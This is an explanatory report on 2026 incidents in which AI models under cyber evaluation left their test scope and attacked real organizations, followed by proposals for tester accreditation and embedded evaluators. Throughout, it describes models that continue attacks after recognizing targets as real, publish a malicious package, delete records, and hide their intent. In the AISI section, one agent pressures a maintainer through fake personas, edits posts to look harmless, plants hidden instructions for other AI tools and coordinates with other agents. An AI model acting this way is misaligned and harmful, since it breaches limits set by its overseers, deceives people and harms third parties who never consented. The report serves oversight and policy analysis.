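| When (2026) | Model | Who ran the test | Organizations reached | When the developer learned of it | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | At least one | August, from its own search | September 9 |
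| From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Three | July 24, from its own search | July 30 |
| May | Google's Gemini | Irregular | Three | Late July, from Irregular | September 18 |
| By late July | An OpenAI model | Irregular | One | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
| By late July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular, with Meta | One | Late July | August 5 |

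*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the earliest known breach, which happened in January. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the quit command from working. After seven more attempts to quit, the model searched more widely and found the open internet connection. It got into another organization's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information, stopping only when it had used up its token budget. Both companies contributed to the breach. Irregular's environment was open to the internet, and a working quit command would have ended the run before the model got out.

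In an incident dating from April, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead, collecting credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognized that the company was real but continued. Anthropic reported in September, but not in July, that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

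Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install code from. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of the company's systems. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real.

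In May, Gemini got into three companies, one of which had the same name as its fictional target. Google said that the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, that the companies suffered no harm, and that it didn't consider the behavior misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Anthropic's experience is a reason to be cautious about taking reassurance from Gemini's stopping. When Anthropic's researchers restarted their internal model from different points in its run, it usually carried on with the attack, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

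By late July, OpenAI (2026) had said that one of its models also attacked a real website that shared a fictional target's name. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model broke into a company and changed that company's internal systems.

The table may list the same organization more than once, so its entries can't be added up to get a total. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real domain. The company that owns the domain never agreed to take part in any test, and rival developers' models may have attacked it one after another.

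### How the breaches came to light

There is no public sign that Irregular or any of the developers noticed a breach as it happened. The discovery began when OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and started searching its own test transcripts. By the next day, it had identified three breaches. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. The two organizations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything.

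Anthropic searched 141,006 runs but missed the January breach because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Its staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR, which had not yet started work. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In a letter of September 2, US Representative Casar (2026) told Anthropic that nothing in its answers to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The record supports him. Anthropic had written two days earlier that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. Casar also asked again whether anyone had logged the network traffic and whose job it was to read the logs, which Anthropic's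 first reply had not addressed.

Irregular says such breaches are hard to spot because a hacking test is itself an attack, so ordinary security tools flag nearly all of the enormous amount of text it produces. The breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, a similar rate of about 1 in 23,500.

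Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec criticized Irregular in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, saying, "This is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing." The tests were supposed to be offline, so any connection to the public internet would have shown that something was wrong. Irregular is right that it is hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one by reading transcripts, but noticing a connection doesn't require making that distinction.

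The developers also differed in how quickly they told the public. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed the breaches six days after learning of them. Google took about seven weeks and confirmed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Irregular said in August that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. But Google, which Irregular had told in late July, had still not commented, and readers of Irregular's post would have thought the list of affected developers was complete.

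### Who took the blame

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as The Star reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google pointed to a bug in the testing environment. OpenAI also cited a misconfiguration, and promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers. Anthropic said that both it and Irregular could have prevented the breaches by checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs, and that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

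Irregular attributed the shared company name to human error. It said that the incidents the developers disclosed all came from a single scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also complained that outside readers couldn't check anything in the post, which gave neither dates nor a total number of incidents.

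Irregular's claim about a single scenario also conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The name clash explains only one of them. The common fault was the open internet connection, which lasted for months. Anthropic says the model in the January breach got out by the same route as the research model, whose breach Casar's letter dates to June.

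Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure. He said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the company had solved the problem the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He must have meant the day Irregular learned of the problem.

Developers are also partly to blame, because they are responsible for how their models behave. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September the company admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers edited the record of the PyPI attack to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of that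 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

Anthropic still thinks that none of its breaches would have happened in a properly isolated environment. This is probably true, and it makes Irregular's error the more immediate cause. But a contractor cannot retrain a reckless model and may not know how reckless it is until the test has begun. Anthropic itself had not discovered this in its checks before release.

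### Who would have to pay

The tester Irregular's contracts with the developers aren't publicly known to the extent of showing how they divide the cost of such damage. A contract could settle which of the two companies pays, but it can't take away the rights of a victim who didn't sign it. The Record noted in August that the breaches could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that no company had said whether it had told regulators. Google later said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

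The Next Web, in *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*, argues that the developer and contractor share responsibility for a faulty test environment, and that no independent regulator checks its safety. The developer's share includes the decision to switch off safeguards. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorizes reduced safeguards during tests.

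Testing contracts may also need to change. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that they usually list the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping, but rest on the assumption that the environment works as both sides expect. It calls for every test to leave a "receipt", so that a customer can find out months later whether its runs used a faulty setup. Such records might have kept Anthropic from overlooking the January transcripts.

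### The conditions for resuming

Anthropic's halt of July 23 applied to all cyber evaluations. The internal ones resumed after a brief pause, and the external ones had resumed by August 31, when Anthropic set out its conditions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

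- **Isolation.** By default, the test has no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model's API. The tester verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned scope.
- **Checks in advance.** The tester has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
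- **Scope.** The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It instructs the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- **Monitoring.** An automatic monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes out of scope.

These practices fit the failures well. The prompts in all four of Anthropic's incidents contained a false statement about the internet and set no limits on where the model could search. Confirming in advance that the task could be solved would not have prevented the January breach, because the model made its task impossible during the run. But verifying the isolation, or having the model look for ways out, could have revealed the open connection it used. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, and it has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts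 in real time. It asks outside testers for a commitment but does not describe any inspection.

Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, increased human review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree with customers in writing on each test's setup and to check before each run that fictional names don't match real ones. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This removes the main cause of the breaches but makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Both Irregular and Lahav have argued that some tests need controlled internet access.

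### One contractor and four developers

Developers that use the same contractor are all exposed to its mistakes. Each of the four developers had its own security staff, yet the same fault let all of their models out. Separate ranges would probably have had faults too, but different ones, so a single error would have affected fewer models.

Rare failures are also more likely to show up at a contractor than at any one of its customers. Suppose that a model breaks out in 1 of every 23,500 runs, as in Anthropic's first search, and that a test campaign consists of 5,000 runs (an invented number). The chance of at least one breach is then about 19% for a developer that buys one campaign, which it could reasonably consider modest, but 88% for a contractor that runs ten. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but four of Anthropic's six breaches came from the same scenario. Such clustering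 makes a campaign without any breach more likely, but it also lets one bad scenario cause several breaches at once.

Sharing a contractor has advantages too. Once Anthropic had reported the problem to Irregular, Irregular could warn its other customers within days and fix the environment for all of them. If the four developers had used separate ranges, each would have had to find its own fault, and three of them had found nothing by themselves. Spreading the work over more contractors would also give more organizations logins to attacker models.

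### Why developers still use contractors

AI developers use contractors for their skill. Outside evaluators have specialized knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic says its partners offer more varied environments than it could build alone. Globes estimates that without Irregular's sandbox, the large developers would need hundreds of security staff for manual testing. A government that wanted to test hospitals or power companies would face the same shortage of skills and staff, usually with less money to hire people.

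Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients over the breaches and that its relationships with them had strengthened. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic also said it looked forward to more joint work. The developers may have stayed because few others can do what Irregular does, or because they know that some of the mistakes were their own.

However, designing a realistic attack and keeping a model contained are different skills. The breaches show that Irregular was poor at containment, but they don't cast doubt on its ability to design attacks. The developers' deadlines of two or three days can't have helped, since Charnock and colleagues consider 20 business days the minimum for outside testing. Developers could reduce the risk of breaches without any new technology by giving their contractors more time.

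Contractors are less convincing as independent judges, because they work for the companies they assess and those companies largely set the conditions of the test. In Anthropic's case, Irregular was closer to a supplier, because Anthropic ran its own models in an environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic asked METR for an outside judgment of the breaches. METR has at least eight weeks to investigate, compared with six days at OpenAI's offices. It may read transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.

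## Accreditation of outside testers

The four developers chose Irregular themselves, and no regulator checked that its ranges were closed to the internet. British banks have less freedom to choose who attacks them. Since 2014, the UK's financial regulators have run CBEST, a scheme in which accredited companies break into a bank's live systems with the bank's permission. CBEST predates AI attackers, but its designers also had to decide who may attack, what they may target and who sees the results.

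### One bank test from start to finish

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can ask for a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, or a bank can volunteer. The bank being tested sets up a control group, a small team of senior staff who manage the test. It hires one outside company to study its likely attackers and another to carry out the attack.

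Scoping and hiring take about six weeks. The regulator picks services whose failure could hurt customers or the financial system, and the bank lists the computer systems behind them. They agree on what the testers should try to do, such as reading data, altering it or making a system unavailable. The Bank of England expects the attack to target live systems unless there are legal or ethical obstacles. The testers must have permission for every system in scope, or they could be breaking the UK's Computer Misuse Act.

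Over the next ten weeks or so, the intelligence company looks at the bank as a criminal would and writes attack scenarios based on real cases. It has to consider malicious employees and compromised suppliers. Because criminals may spend months preparing and ignore the law, the bank gives the testers descriptions of its systems to offset their disadvantage. If the company finds a serious hole, it must tell the control group immediately. The bank may repair it, and the testers can then pretend it is still there. Before the attack, the testers present their plan, including start and stop dates, at a three-hour workshop where the regulator comments on the scenarios.

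The attack lasts about 14 weeks. Only the control group knows about it. This group usually consists of one expert for each system and a few people senior enough to make decisions. They don't tell the bank's security staff, because the test also measures whether the staff notice the intruders and how they respond. The control group can stop the attack at any time if it fears damage. If a scenario would end in destruction, the group may let the testers continue until they are able to do the damage, then have them stop.

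The testers report their findings and assess how well the bank detected and responded to their attacks. The bank removes personal data and technical details, such as system names and network addresses, from the reports before the regulator receives them. In the last four weeks of the test, the bank completes a repair plan, which the regulator then supervises. A whole test takes 9 to 12 months on average.

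The regulators publish common weaknesses without naming banks. Intertek's *Threat-Led Cyber Security Testing* reports that the 2025 findings consistently included fundamental security flaws. A commentator quoted by Professional Security said that 13 CBEST tests had identified 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. He called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted banks to add their own continuous automated testing. The recurring flaws suggest that testing alone doesn't fix an industry's security, but they don't show that CBEST failed the banks it tested, because the published findings don't track individual banks from test to test.

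### Who may attack a bank

CBEST accredits companies and certifies individuals. A testing company must belong to CREST, a membership body for security firms that has an enforceable code of conduct, and must employ people who have passed CREST's exams. A certified attack manager must show skill in managing risks to working systems as well as in breaking into them. Certified staff approve all major activities.

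The bank and its testers must also report each other's misconduct. A bank must tell CREST if a tester manipulates the process, and must alert the regulator if it suspects that unqualified staff are doing the work. Testers must tell the regulator if the bank leaves weak systems out of the test, warns its security staff about it, or presses for a favorable report.

The European Central Bank brought a similar approach to the EU in 2018 under the name TIBER-EU. The EU has since made such testing binding through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to *TLPT, CBEST and TIBER-EU*. Under DORA, selected financial companies must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. Their outside testers need professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Under DORA's detailed rules, testing companies must provide five references from earlier assignments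 and a team leader with five years of experience. CREST, which accredits testers for a related scheme, says the financial company remains in control throughout and must name a senior executive accountable for the test.

Insurance covering damage to third parties would have helped the organizations that AI models broke into during Irregular's tests. Requirements for references and years of experience would be harder to adopt. A company that began testing AI attackers two years ago cannot have a team leader with five years of experience at it, and experience of attacking banks by hand is weak evidence that someone can contain an AI agent.

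### What carries over to AI attackers

The rule on permission carries over best, but it needs to be stricter for AI. A human tester with an internet connection can choose to attack only the systems on the list, whereas an attacker model with the same connection may attack organizations that never agreed to the test, as the contractor breaches showed. A license to run an attacker model should therefore require either a network from which it can reach only organizations that have agreed, or a monitor that has been shown to stop it from going beyond them.

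Halting a test also needs to be automated. A control group can telephone a human team, but an AI agent can take many actions before anyone answers. California's lawsuit alleges that in the September episode, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes but took another two hours to intervene. A bank could still decide when to stop, as long as software can carry out the decision immediately and stops the test automatically if nobody responds.

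Attacker models are harder to certify than human testers. An exam can give some evidence that a person will stop before an attack becomes destructive, and that person's judgment will probably be the same next month, but a new version of a model may behave quite differently. Accreditors could certify the people and companies that run attacker models, but they would also need to test how reliably each new version stays within its assigned targets.

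A CBEST test is harder to keep secret when the attacker is an AI model rather than a human. If a tester runs the model through a developer's API, descriptions of the bank's weaknesses pass through the developer's computers. The developer might store them for safety monitoring, and an insider or a thief could then find them. CBEST already lets outside suppliers join the control group if they accept the same confidentiality rules, and a developer could join on those terms. Alternatively, the bank or tester could run the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights.

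The pace of AI progress can also make test results outdated. Outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If a bank chose its attacker model at the start of a year-long test, criminals could have a better one by the end. Accreditors could solve much of this problem by approving testers for a fixed period, so that testers can repeat the attack with each new model without redoing scoping and procurement.

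### Rules for evaluators and auditors of AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating who gets an attacker model. Developers who sign this voluntary code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They must show expertise in the risk they are testing and suitable information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which would help with the secrecy problem in a bank test.

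The code therefore allows outsiders to run an attacker model only to measure it, not to use it against a bank or hospital. Meeting the code's conditions doesn't entitle an evaluator to access, because the developer decides whom to hire.

The state laws are about inspection. California's AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would help a client identify an auditor, but not judge whether the auditor can keep a model contained. Illinois's SB 315 is an audit law, and an audit lets outsiders inspect a company but gives them no right to run its models against someone else.

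*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more ambitious audits that examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its protection against theft and the way it makes safety decisions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much trust an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential information and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

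The assurance levels, like the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, don't measure how much harm a tester could do, so a high level wouldn't amount to a license to run an attacker model. But other parts of the proposal could support such a license. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program with several tiers and with endorsements for specialties, which could include running attacker models safely. They also want legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors who follow established practices. And they propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to revoke accreditation.

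### Bringing the tester to the model

A developer can have testers work at its offices instead of handing out logins. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with about the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control."

Both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not license anyone to run an attacker model.

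Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

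On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

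OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. The table compares the two companies' arrangements, based on Reuters, thezvi, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
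| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluate models and test them adversarially | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for attempts by models to undermine control over them | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
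| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run; a second assessment is not final |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the models' internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

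OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

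OpenAI answers that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. OpenAI also says the program supports its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi finds that plausible but considers the program a retreat from Altman's earlier promise. If both judgments are right, a company can honor the accord while giving outsiders much less access than an employee has.

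Embedding has a clear advantage for custody because the testers work on machines that the developer controls. But the seven projects in the table examine developers and their models rather than the defenses of a bank or a hospital. A hospital could send the developer a copy of its network for an embedded team to attack, but this would reveal the hospital's weaknesses to a private company, and any inaccuracy in the copy would make the results less reliable.

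### Payment, competition and paperwork

Testers who hope for another contract have a reason to go easy on the client. This conflict remains under CBEST because the bank hires and pays its attackers, but the regulator can ask for drafts as well as final reports, so it could notice if a tester softened a finding under pressure. No regulator can ask embedded evaluators for their drafts, and developers choose their own reviewers.

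Accenture's position at Anthropic is the hardest to defend. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators also should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but its consultants still have a business relationship to protect.

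METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which shows that evaluators can do without developers' money. Outside funding solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator still needs the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that keep a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Of these, standard terms would help evaluators like METR most, because they would no longer have to bargain for access each time.

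The pool of evaluators is small. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has tested models for both. Apollo helped stress-test OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behavior before agreeing to assess the company's models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. None of this proves bias, but a developer that wanted an experienced evaluator without such ties would have few choices.

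Developers also share less with evaluators who work for several companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's team partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Developers and evaluators have discussed banning evaluators from working inside two of these companies at once. A ban would protect secrets better, but with so few evaluators now, it would leave some developers without an experienced one.

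Accreditation could worsen the shortage of testers at first, since some would not meet the requirements. In the longer run it could attract new companies, because security firms have little reason to train staff for work they can get only if one of a few developers invites them. In Britain, regulators ask important banks for CBEST tests, which gives accredited firms steady work. Governments could create similar demand for tests using AI attackers by requiring them for hospitals or power grids and publishing a list of approved testers.

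More staff would help too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get teams with decades of practice. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

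If accreditation relies on paperwork, testers may learn to pass it without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise." They want findings to state the assumptions behind them and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A tester's license could work the same way, lapsing after a breach, a major change to the tester's environment or the arrival of a much stronger attacker model.

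Even good evaluators need security checks. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and the key worked only for public models. If the key had given access to a helpful-only model, the attackers would have had an attacker model until someone noticed the theft.

A written policy on key storage or network isolation is weak evidence that a tester would keep an attacker model contained. An accreditor could instead run a practical exam. It could leave a hidden way out of the applicant's test range that leads only to a simulated internet, run an attacker model inside the range, and measure how long the applicant takes to notice an escape and stop the run. The exam would cost more than an inspection of documents, and applicants who knew about it might be more alert than usual. To avoid that extra alertness,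 CBEST keeps its attacks secret from the bank's security staff, and an accreditor could likewise schedule the exam without telling the people who watch the logs.

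## The UK AI Security Institute and the incident of July 2026

A government that doesn't want to rely on paid testers can employ its own. Britain has done so since November 2023 through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI is publicly funded and doesn't sell AI models. In July 2026, models it was testing attacked real people and organizations. The same thing happened that year in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular.

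### What developers give the institute

AISI has £360 million of government funding and about 100 employees, many from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

Under voluntary agreements, developers give AISI much more access to their models than customers get. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had supplied models without guardrails and prototypes of its safeguards. AISI said that OpenAI and Anthropic had also provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. By 2026, AISI could switch off the developers' cyber classifiers during its tests. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only government body outside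 the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

As far as is publicly known, the developers keep the weights. AISI runs the models, chooses their targets and sees the results, but only as long as the developers agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

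This became a problem in September 2026. AISI said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the new Mythos 5.1. Later that month, news outlets reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reportedly wanted to make sure American models were secure before partners received them.

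In October, after the administration had reportedly dropped its request, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

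### The July test

The incident, which AISI filed as INC-2026-07-28-01, began as a comparison of two cyber ranges, one established and one new. AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Sandboxes isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the model developers' cyber classifiers.

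In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, which took place between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Mythos 5's runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created. If the runs had been independent, the share with such actions might have been lower.

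Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt at a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. The agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then used accounts for several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI tools into running its code.

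The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented a worse outcome.

### How AISI noticed

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut its staff's access to the most capable models.

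AISI itself noticed the incident while the test was still running, which no developer did in the contractor breaches. But agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since July 25, so up to three days passed without an alarm before the quick response. The alert also depended on luck. General network monitoring picked up the agent's unusual route out, but it might have missed an ordinary connection to GitHub.

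AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by then AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behavior. AISI was about as prompt as Anthropic and OpenAI had been with the breaches in Irregular's environments, and much faster than Google.

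AISI also said that the public cannot get the models in the configurations it tested. This is less reassuring for the companies Anthropic has approved to use Mythos 5. iTnews points out that Anthropic gives them the model without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

### Why the agents left the range

In July the agents could use the internet connection AISI had given them, and none broke out of its sandbox. AISI had studied the danger of such escapes closely and published a benchmark of them in March.

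AISI attributes its agents' behavior to several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. OpenAI's agents had also been working on impossible tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. But some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

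AISI also had not told the agents to stay off the live internet or to leave real people alone. It had assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, didn't need such instructions. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

In December 2025 the UK government could still say that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. But AISI had some warning before the incident. On July 21, 2026, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but models that cheat are already ignoring the limits the tester intended.

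### Replaying the attack

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of this question. Both had replayed parts of the attack to see what Mythos 5 would do.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report AISI's study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so from time to time it replaces the record of its work with a summary. AISI's researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the responses to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

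The researchers applied up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 about the situation instead of letting it continue. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it continued its task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits.

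A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would often put such a rule in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight than it would in a summary of its own work. Still, a tester who relied on the instruction alone would run a real risk of the model attacking a stranger.

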